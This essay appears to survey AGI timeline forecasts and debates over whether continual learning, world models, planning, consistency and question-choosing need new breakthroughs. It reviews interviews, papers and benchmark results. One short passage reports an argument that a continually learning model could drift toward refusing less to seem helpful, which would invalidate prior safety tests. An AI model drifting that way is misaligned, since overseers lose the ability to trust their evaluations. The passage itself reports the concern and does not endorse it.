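| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 | Probably one or two, if pushed |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031 to 2034 | Lists missing abilities |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years; about 2030 | By 2031 | About 50-50 |
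| Published June 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | Labs can see what else they need |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 | Not reported |

The February forecast comes from a summit in New Delhi that Observer (2026) covered, the June one from a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, and the October one from a Wall Street Journal profile. In the nine months between Davos and October, the middle of his range moved about four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029.

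Hassabis may have changed his mind less than this suggests. When asked on 20VC whether AGI now seemed closer than he had thought, he said "not really". In 2010, he and Shane Legg extrapolated compute and algorithmic progress and predicted that AGI would take about 20 years, which gives 2030. In January 2025 he said three to five years, which also includes 2030. The longer ranges he gave the following winter therefore look like the exception. He might have meant them as cautious outer limits, or had the hardest parts of his definition in mind. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) calls the exact trajectory disputed, because outlets cite different earlier figures. It is unclear how much his forecast has shifted since January, though the direction is clear enough.

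Hassabis gave some of his reasons at Stanford. Agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had begun to be useful that year, and several things he had expected later had already arrived. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* also attributes part of his October confidence to agents. It adds that he has admitted using urgent language partly so that governments and the public take AGI seriously, which is a reason to be careful with his more dramatic phrases. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives progress at his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, as another reason. The report's evidence for that progress is mostly a $2.1 billion funding round, a plan for a first human trial and the company's own accuracy figures, none of which reveals much about general intelligence.

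It is unclear whether Hassabis still thought in October that AGI needed a breakthrough, because none of these accounts of the profile quotes him on the question. Tom's Guide lists abilities that are still missing, but takes them from the April interview with Y Combinator. The even odds he gave that month are still the best evidence of his view.

Better agents might have shortened his estimate by convincing him that existing methods will go further than he thought. They might also help researchers find the missing ideas sooner, since he said on 20VC that coding and mathematics tools already help laboratories build the next generation of models. Or DeepMind may believe it has found one of the ideas. Two undiscovered breakthroughs arriving at the historical pace would fit badly with the October forecast, since even at the looser rate of one every two and a half years, they would take five years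 on average.

### People who think more is missing

**Ilya Sutskever** helped build AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI, and left in 2024 to start the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field is now returning to research. He expects more data, parameters and compute to bring further progress, but not another leap like those of the past decade, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese article about his company. One of the most basic problems, in his view, is that models generalise far worse than people, meaning they cope less well with situations unlike their training.

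This is a more fundamental criticism than Hassabis's, because a memory system might be added to a current model, whereas poor generalisation may come from the way the model learns. The Information reports that Sutskever expects an AI that can learn new knowledge as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045, a range as wide as one would expect if the forecast depends on a discovery.

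Sutskever's division of history into an age of research and an age of scaling is not a very convincing guide to when discoveries happen. On the strict list of breakthroughs, two fall in the age of research and one in the shorter age of scaling, which is nearly the same rate. On the loose list, there are three in each. Companies kept finding new methods while they scaled. In August 2026, 机器之心 reported an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. The rumour is very weak evidence, but a confirmed result would favour the early end of Sutskever's range.

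**Richard Sutton** disagrees with people who believe in scale, though many of them cite his 2019 essay. "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He now considers language models an example of both, because they allowed enormous scaling but learn from human text, which is finite. He calls synthetic data, or training material generated by programs, "a big mistake" because people must still decide what to generate and any simulation is tiny compared with the world. He argues that a system has to keep learning after release, since none can learn everything it will need beforehand.

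Huang objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed, a former student of Sutton's who co-founded the company Oak Lab with him, answered that engineers had to build the simulator and probably had to correct it repeatedly. That is a fair point about cost, but it doesn't show that the approach fails, and companies will pay many engineers if the product is valuable enough.

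Sutton describes fluent language as 20% or a quarter of intelligence, but he is optimistic about the rest. Updating a whole network on one new example damages its older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton says is "totally curable". He would give every parameter its own learning speed, so that most barely change, and keep adding new random units so that the network can keep learning. He hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years. He gave no date for AGI in the interview, though he called the larger goal "within reach".

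**Yann LeCun**, another pioneer of deep learning, disagrees most directly with the claim that foundation models will be part of AGI. He regards language models as a dead end because learning to predict text does not give them a usable model of the physical world. Hassabis agrees that world models are important, but DeepMind builds its own on top of Gemini. Hassabis told Y Combinator that, given what foundation models have already been shown to do, he couldn't imagine them turning out to be a dead end in a couple of years. Panda (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts artificial general intelligence within 8 yrs* that he sees the foundation model learning roughly how the world works, with reinforcement learning and planning added on top.

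Past success is good evidence that foundation models are useful, but weaker evidence that the missing part can be added to them. Javed gives a reason to doubt that it can. He says developers could not apply Oak Lab's algorithms to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires knowledge. But he calls the result a new foundation model, so this approach might still count as keeping foundation models under Hassabis's wording.

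The timeline depends partly on whether a new method works with existing models. If it does, companies can use it within months. If it requires starting over, Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, and he thinks large companies are too committed to their products to accept that. Catching up would then take years after the discovery.

None of these people is a neutral judge. Sutskever and Sutton have founded companies to pursue their own answers, and Google sells access to foundation models. Hassabis also predicts that laboratories able to invent new algorithms will pull ahead, and credits Google and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. These interests are a reason to treat their views with caution but not to dismiss them, since people also choose their companies because of what they already believe.

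| Person | What is missing | Expected date | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Continual learning, memory, long-term planning, consistency | 2028 to 2029 | List April 2026, date October 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Generalisation as good as a person's | About 2030 to 2045, for human-level learning | November 2025 |
| Richard Sutton | Continual learning, self-made abstractions for planning | No AGI date given | 2026 |
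| Yann LeCun, as Hassabis describes him | A different foundation from language models | No AGI date given | January and April 2026 |
| Gary Marcus | The full human range, including invention | Not this decade | Mid-2026 |

### A missing idea need not mean a late date

Researchers look for new ideas while companies build data centres, so the search and the construction overlap. Suppose AGI needs one new idea and an amount of compute that companies will first have in 2030. If somebody finds the idea in 2028 and it is ready to use by 2030, it causes no delay. If somebody finds it in 2033, AGI arrives at least three years later than if compute were the only requirement. A forecaster who believes a breakthrough is missing should therefore add only the time, if any, between when companies have enough compute and when the idea is ready to use.

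The forecasts show that views on whether a breakthrough is needed are only loosely connected to predicted dates. In January 2025, according to the Free Press Journal, Amodei predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2028. Hassabis's latest range begins in 2028, and as recently as April he gave even odds that an idea was missing. His date is much closer to Amodei's than to the far end of Sutskever's range, although he and Sutskever both take seriously the possibility that scaling will not be enough.

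## The abilities said to be missing

Whether AGI needs another breakthrough depends partly on how well software built around present models can make up for the abilities they lack. If it works well enough, engineers will probably add it without needing a new idea. Researchers have studied this most closely for continual learning. There is less evidence on world models, long-range planning, consistency and choosing new questions.

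### Frozen weights, context and notes

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning from experience after its release and retains both what it learns and what it knew before. Most assistants can't do this because their parameters, also called weights, stay fixed.

A frozen model can still use new information in its context window. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on invented facts, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. By a lenient standard, the original model answered 4% of the questions correctly, and 91% when the prompt included the fact. But the model loses access to the fact when the conversation ends. A long context also requires a lot of computation. A standard transformer processes every earlier token to produce the next one, so the computation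 per token grows with the amount of text before it.

Claude and ChatGPT partly get around this by storing notes and loading them into later conversations. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, suggests that the method doesn't work very well yet because models are bad at writing and using the notes. To write a good note, a model has to identify what information a fresh copy of itself would lack and predict how that copy would respond to the note. Better models might learn to do this without any breakthrough. Notes also have an advantage over weights because a company can correct or delete a note without retraining the model, according to *RADE* (2026), a proposal for safer deployment.

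### Why more training can erase old skills

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model after release, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton calls curable. A network spreads each skill over many weights, and each weight helps with many skills. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, both equal to 5, and does an old task correctly whenever a + b = 10. A new task requires a = 9. Training on the new task raises a to 9 and leaves b at 5, because b doesn't affect the new task. The sum is now 14, so the model fails the old task. Setting b to 1 would have satisfied both tasks, but nothing in the new examples pushes b toward 1.

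Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing in old examples, but this takes a lot of computation if a model has to learn something every hour. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes two other strategies: slowing changes to important weights and adding capacity for new skills. Sutton's plan for continual learning combines versions of both. In the brain, the hippocampus seems to store new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Nested Learning similarly lets different parts of a network update at different speeds. A prototype predicted text better than a standard transformer, but Gabe Goodhart, an IBM software architect, told IBM that the results did not solve the problem of forgetting.

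O'Neill and colleagues measured how severe the problem can be. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked it about the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught every fact by repeating the same statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples for each fact, including paraphrases and consequences. The way they taught the later facts made the difference. In a separate experiment with ten later facts, accuracy on the original fact was 44% to 48% when they taught the later ones with varied examples, and 8% to 9% when they used repeated statements.

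Some of the forgotten knowledge was still in the weights. When the model failed every question about a fact it had been taught by repetition, the original statement typically kept 69% of the gain in log-likelihood from training. This is mildly encouraging, because a better method might restore access to such facts. But twenty facts is fewer than a new employee has to learn on the first morning, and even the best training left the model wrong more than half the time.

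### Methods that update a model

*Are we in a continual learning overhang*, another online essay, points out that models already have two very good memories, their weights and their context. What they lack is a reliable way to move knowledge from the context into the weights. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose one. Their method starts from questions with expert answers:

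1. The same model takes two roles. As the student, it sees only the question. As the teacher, it sees the question and the expert's answer.
2. The student writes an answer of its own.
3. At each token of that answer, a program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

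For a question x and an expert answer c, training reduces the difference between the student's distribution over answers y, π(y | x), and the teacher's, π(y | x, c). The teacher is the same model but is also given c, so its answers stay fairly close to what the student would have written. The weights can therefore change less than in ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the expert's words.

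The researchers used this method to teach a seven-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98% against 80%. It also learned three skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a three-billion-parameter model, but was four points better at seven billion and seven points better at 14 billion.

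Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning, and Shenfeld and colleagues still found some forgetting. More seriously, somebody has to supply good examples, whereas an employee often has to work out from messy experience what the right answer would have been. *CLaaS* (2026) comes closer to the employee's situation by updating a model's weights using feedback on what the model does after release.

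Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, change the weights while the model reads. Their model can look back directly over only about 8,000 tokens. It reads a document in batches of about 1,000 tokens and predicts each token from the text before it. After every batch, a program adjusts some of the weights to reduce the prediction error:

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient over the batch

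The gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A 128,000-token document produces about 128 updates. The program changes only certain layers in the last quarter of the network, which keeps training stable and saves compute. The developers put a frozen layer alongside each of these layers to limit forgetting. Before release, they train the starting weights so that the network performs well after the updates.

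With three billion parameters, this model used long documents as well as a standard transformer did, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It compresses what it reads, so it isn't designed to recall every detail. It also starts each new document from the same original weights, so it has no memory that lasts from one job to the next.

In November 2026, researchers at six American universities reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) that a model with 27 billion parameters had edited its own weights directly, without any training. The model received its graded answers to mathematics problems and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, the model submitted an edit in only three of eight sessions,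 and every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models in the same family made no edit or broke themselves. For this to become continual learning, the improvements would have to accumulate and come from ordinary work as well as graded exercises.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model with eight billion parameters, and none handled every kind of change well. Self-distillation was the only one to finish a series of three unrelated tasks with every score at or above its starting level. But when the researchers used it to train the model on monthly changes to Wikipedia, the model's score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning handled the changing facts better, but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where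 the feedback was mostly noise.

A method that protects old knowledge tends to protect outdated beliefs too, so the system also needs a way to tell what it should keep. Continual learning may therefore require more than one breakthrough, although all of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Pretraining is a kind of imitation, since the model learns to predict what people wrote. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that this cannot produce a true continual learner. Suppose developers train a network to imitate a game-playing program that improves over a million rounds by changing its own weights, and then freeze the network. To keep improving as the program did, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only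 its temporary internal activity, which Byrnes considers impossible.

He also describes a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. The concepts build on each other, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many such steps it can take before it has to produce output. The model can write notes for itself, but it has to read them with the same frozen weights, so Byrnes expects it to understand them no better than the textbooks. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she studied, and she would start to understand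 pages that had meant nothing to her.

One commenter objected that written reasoning removes the limit on the number of steps. A model could work out what a matrix is, write a short explanation that suits the way it processes text, and use that explanation to reach the next concept. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that later prove useful. Byrnes replied that such an explanation is just one more page of textbook. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires learning this deep, since models already know the relevant fields and plenty of improvements need few new concepts.

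So they disagree about whether any text can make a deep and unfamiliar concept usable to a frozen network. The success of reasoning models doesn't settle this, because they mostly work with concepts from their training data. Byrnes said nobody had run his experiment, which would require training a large model from scratch. A cheaper version could use an invented branch of mathematics with twenty concepts, each defined in terms of the one before. If accuracy collapsed beyond a certain depth, however much the model wrote, that would support Byrnes's view.

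Even if Byrnes is right, his main argument applies only to models whose weights are frozen. He leaves aside systems in which software collects new data and keeps training the model, because then the learning comes from that software. But he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and get them into their own weights. When a commenter challenged this by citing a recent system that seemed to do mathematics in a humanlike way, he replied that time would tell.

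### The reply that the obstacle is cost and product design

Others think companies could make models learn continually but have had little reason to. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", as the news site Transformer reports in *Teaching AI to learn*. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

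Providers have good commercial reasons to keep weights frozen. If each customer's model learned separately, the provider would have to store and run different weights for every customer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so full copies for a million customers would need about a million terabytes. Small add-on sets of weights would take far less space but could also hold less of what the model learned. Whenever the provider released a better model, each customer's version would have to learn its job again.

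Frozen models are also more predictable. Goodhart told IBM that developers rely on static weights to build trust, because a system that worked yesterday should work today. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that safety testing also depends on this predictability. A model that kept learning from its users might gradually refuse fewer requests because saying yes seemed more helpful. The original test of what it refuses would then no longer be accurate.

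These reasons might keep a company from releasing a working method, but the published experiments suggest that researchers don't yet have one that works in general. If cost were the only obstacle, they should be able to make one small model learn for months by spending a lot on it, but small models become unreliable after twenty facts. Supporters of the cost explanation can point out that self-distillation worked better in larger models. *CLaaS*, however, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow. Douglas's year is almost over, and the published methods fall short of his prediction, though laboratories may have better unreleased ones.

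### What ARC-AGI-3 reveals about memory

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are useful here because the testers ran the same model with two kinds of memory. In each of the benchmark's games, the model has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. OpenAI estimates that the average participant would have scored 48% on the public games by this standard.

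ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward visible notes of its choice but loses its private reasoning between moves. In the other, it keeps its private reasoning, and software condenses a long history, a step called compaction. The model's weights don't change in either set-up.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept, history condensed |
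|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the highest scores in each set-up, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both set-ups use the same level of effort, the gain ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Better memory also reduced the cost of the test at maximum effort, from about $26,000 in the standard set-up to about $17,000 in the other.

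The score in the bottom row rose by more than 60 points, even though a model set to no reasoning effort should have had little private reasoning to keep. Compaction may therefore have caused much of the gain. ARC Prize made both changes together, so we can't tell from its scores how much each contributed.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much. The official software had deleted Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a record of recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time.

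According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts such settings as fair if the developer offers them to all customers and did not design them for the benchmark. He rules out software that contains knowledge of the test.

Poor memory within a task can therefore hide a lot of ability, but it doesn't explain all of the progress. Sol scored 38.3% with the better memory, well below Astra's 62.7% without it, although the two scores come from different sets of games. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

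The comparison is much less informative about continual learning, because the model only has to remember a game while playing it. A better test would have the model play several hundred related games in a row and measure whether it learned the last ones faster than the first, without getting worse at the earlier ones.

Astra's notes are slightly relevant to Byrnes's argument. The model invented a compact notation for the games and used it to track objects and plan its moves. A frozen network can therefore invent symbols and use them later. However, the games have fairly simple rules compared with a subject like linear algebra, which has many layers of concepts.

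ARC Prize calls Astra's performance a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI, because the real world is more complex and open-ended than the games. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, where Astra still fell well short.

### World models

A world model lets a system predict what will happen and plan accordingly. For example, a person who has never seen a particular glass knows that it will probably break if it falls on a stone floor. Language models learn a lot of this kind of knowledge from text, and they can write a simulation in code when they need more precision.

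Astra did this in some of the ARC games when testers gave it a place to run programs. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and the patrols' movements. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. These programs did the main job of a world model, at least for that maze.

Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he describes the result as extraordinarily vindicating. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. His caution seems reasonable, because the games suit this approach unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a short program can describe them completely. It is much harder to write a program that predicts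 how a wet towel will fall or how a customer will react to bad news.

Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik see a deeper problem, described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. Learning by observation, as in pretraining, works well at a large scale but doesn't separate causes from correlations. Learning by action reveals causes but takes a huge number of attempts. The researchers propose a system that switches between the two kinds of learning as needed, as a toddler does. Astra's efficiency suggests that a current model can combine the two in a simple setting. With the better memory and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

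To show that world models are still missing, researchers would need to find situations that a system can describe well but cannot predict, particularly after someone changes one condition. Robots test this directly, because a robot with a wrong model of an object will drop it. In a May 2026 interview, Hassabis still listed the physics of the world among the main gaps, according to notes on the website *Demis Hassabis AGI framework*.

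### Long-range planning

Long-range planning means choosing present actions to reach a distant goal, and changing the plan when circumstances change. A good planner also works at several levels of detail. Someone opening a restaurant has to find a building before choosing the tables, and may have to change the menu if the kitchen is small. New Kerala's report (2026) on Hassabis's speech in New Delhi that February carried the headline "Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans". He acknowledged that models can plan over short periods, according to Digital Watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems*.

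Models partly make up for weak planning by writing down a plan, ticking off steps and having other software check the results. But a model can plan well and still fail a long task. If it has a 95% chance of doing each step correctly and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a hundred-step task less than 1% of the time.

An experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. An eight-billion-parameter model carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Before extra training, it failed every chain of more than one step. After training on a stronger model's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. The researchers attribute the decline to the growing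 history the model has to track.

However, a constant 74% chance of success at each step would give almost the same results: 41%, 22% and 5%. Late steps in a chain may therefore have been no harder than earlier ones. If so, raising the success rate to 97% a step would let the model complete 74% of ten-step chains. The model completed only 60% of the single-step tasks, which does not fit this pattern, but those tasks may have differed in difficulty. The experiment also gave the model its instructions one step at a time, so it tested the model's ability to follow a long task more than its ability to plan one.

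A fair test of planning would give a system a goal and a budget and let it choose the steps over several weeks. Some early choices should bring benefits only much later, and the testers should change the conditions halfway through. If the system did each step well but kept choosing the wrong steps, planning would be the problem. Astra is clearly good at planning in small games, where it can see the effect of an action immediately. It still has trouble with long workflows, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench, but it is unclear from the score alone whether it made bad plans or small mistakes.

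### Consistency across tasks

Hassabis also complains that models do very well on hard problems and then make mistakes on easy ones. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol looked like an example. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, contrasts its ability to refute a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős with its score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games ordinary people can play. OpenAI's experiment later that month showed that much of the gap came from how the test handled memory. With the better settings, Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

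Astra's scores also suggest that some inconsistency comes from poor memory. In the standard set-up, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, and the model did worse with low effort than with none. With better memory, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. If this is true of other tasks, progress on memory could also remove some of the inconsistency on Hassabis's list, which would support his case that only one or two breakthroughs are missing. Poor memory would not explain mistakes on short questions, where there is hardly anything to remember.

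Developers can hide many such mistakes by having a model answer several times and choosing the most common answer, or by giving it a calculator. Choosing the most common answer helps with random slips, but not when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Average scores are a poor way to measure consistency. A model that gets 99% of simple questions right will still give about one wrong answer a day to someone who asks it a hundred a day. Testers could take easy problems, reword each one in fifty ways, and count the problems the model gets right in every version. If larger models kept improving on the average but hardly improved on this measure, that would be good evidence that scaling alone won't provide consistency.

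### Choosing new questions

When AI proves a famous conjecture, it solves a problem that people have already stated and judged worth solving. It is also clear from the statement what a solution would look like. A researcher choosing a new question has none of this help. There are endless unproved true statements, and almost all of them are uninteresting.

ARC-AGI-3 lies in between, because a player has to discover the goal of each game. But the designer has already chosen that goal, and the game signals when the player reaches it. Inventing a game as good as Go, which Hassabis says current systems can't do, would be a harder test. He has also suggested an earlier version of his Einstein test, recorded in *Demis Hassabis AGI framework*, in which a system trained on the physics of 1901 would have to come up with special relativity. This would test more than problem-solving, as long as nobody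 told the system which physics problem to work on.

Current models can usefully suggest large numbers of research questions, but they leave the hardest part, picking out the good ones, to people. If an expert finds ten excellent questions among 10,000 that a model proposed, this shows the expert's good judgement but may not show any by the model. Byrnes wrote in early 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their impressive results, had not yet come up with useful new conceptual frameworks.

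To test for this ability, researchers could ask a system for a short list of questions in a field and publish the list immediately, so that nobody could later drop the failures. They would collect lists of the same length from good human researchers and hide who wrote each one. After several years, they could count how many questions had led other people to new methods or results. If the system's questions did as well as the human ones without any expert choosing among them first, that would be strong evidence of the ability. Because it can take years to find out whether a question was good, a system could have this ability for some time before anyone could demonstrate it.

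## The view that scale is enough

Several confident predictions about what language models would never do have proved wrong. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. GPT-4 answered that question correctly within a year, though LeCun still considers language models a dead end. People who hold the scale-only view expect many of the abilities that models still lack to arrive in the same way, as a by-product of larger and better-trained models. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

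### Todd's four drivers

Supporters point out that models have become more capable at a fairly regular pace as compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown, and that abilities some experts thought impossible appeared without a change in the basic approach. Companies can probably keep increasing compute and efficiency for several more years. If AGI is not too far beyond present models, models will reach it before that growth ends.

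Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, probably gave the clearest version of this argument in early 2025. He identified four drivers of progress and projected each to about 2028.

| Driver | Record by early 2025 | Todd's rough projection |
|---|---|---|
| Larger base models | 300,000 times more effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | The same increase again over GPT-4 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | o1 and o3 | Up to 40,000 times more compute |
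| Longer thinking | About as much as a person does in an hour | 100,000 times longer on valuable tasks |
| Software that turns models into agents | Tasks of about an hour | Tasks of several weeks |

The drivers help each other. A better base model gives reinforcement learning more successful attempts to learn from. A model that reasons reliably can also use more thinking time, which lets an agent finish longer tasks. Developers can then train the next model on the correct solutions.

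Todd estimated that effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, or about 250,000-fold over five years. He did not expect this to last much beyond 2030, when another tenfold increase in the largest training runs would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. AI chips were on course to use more than 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need over 40%. He concluded that either AGI arrives by about 2030 or progress slows a lot. A forecaster who accepts this should put much of the probability of AGI arriving before the early 2030s and lower the yearly chance after that.

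His short-term guesses have held up well so far. He extrapolated that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be between 50% and nearly perfect by the end of 2026. By September, a model had almost completed the hardest tier, which Epoch AI added after he wrote.

### Amodei's version in late 2026

Dario Amodei now puts more weight on AI that helps build AI. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were getting better at building the next generation. In a November essay, he wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future".

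In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes a sharp improvement in the company's pretraining mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Pachocki was discussing one company and one stage of training, so his explanation and Amodei's may both be right. But his is a reason not to assume that AI already accounts for most of the progress.

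Amodei also argues that companies should deliberately slow down, which Todd's argument did not allow for. Anthropic postponed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date. Six weeks would hardly affect an AGI forecast. Amodei's proposal for Congress could matter more, since it would make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

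### Predicting loss is easier than predicting abilities

The most regular trend in AI is in how well models predict text. Researchers give a model text it did not see in training and measure its loss:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on a fixed set of the company's own code and described what the models could do at each level of loss.

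| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in written steps |
| A later internal upgrade | 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |

Pachocki argues that new abilities mainly emerge from better prediction, and that reinforcement learning and other later methods mostly bring them out. He also says it was not at all clear beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

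Modest improvements in loss have repeatedly come with large new abilities, which makes the scale-only view more plausible. It also makes any AGI date based on that view less reliable, because a forecaster can extend the loss curve, but nobody knows what loss corresponds to AGI, or whether any loss does.

Loss has also started falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take one at the later rate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the acceleration might be a measurement artefact. The blogger doubts this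 but notes that OpenAI has admitted the test set is small. Results on ordinary text would help, since code is only one kind of material and OpenAI has strong reasons to train on it.

### Three benchmark trends

Benchmarks measure abilities more directly than loss does.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Earlier result | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Performance on many benchmarks, merged into one scale | About 14 points gained a year since September 2024 | 174 in November 2026 |
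| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of paid freelance projects done at least as well as by a professional | 2.5% in October 2025 | 41.3% in November 2026 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives the longest trend, because it keeps working after individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, which was released about two months earlier, in September. The five-point gain was roughly twice as fast as the trend. If the record rises at the trend's pace, it will be around 202 in late 2028. Nobody knows whether a model with that score would be AGI. As with IQ, the index's units come from a statistical model of test results, and a ten-point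 gain may not mean the same thing at 130 as at 200.

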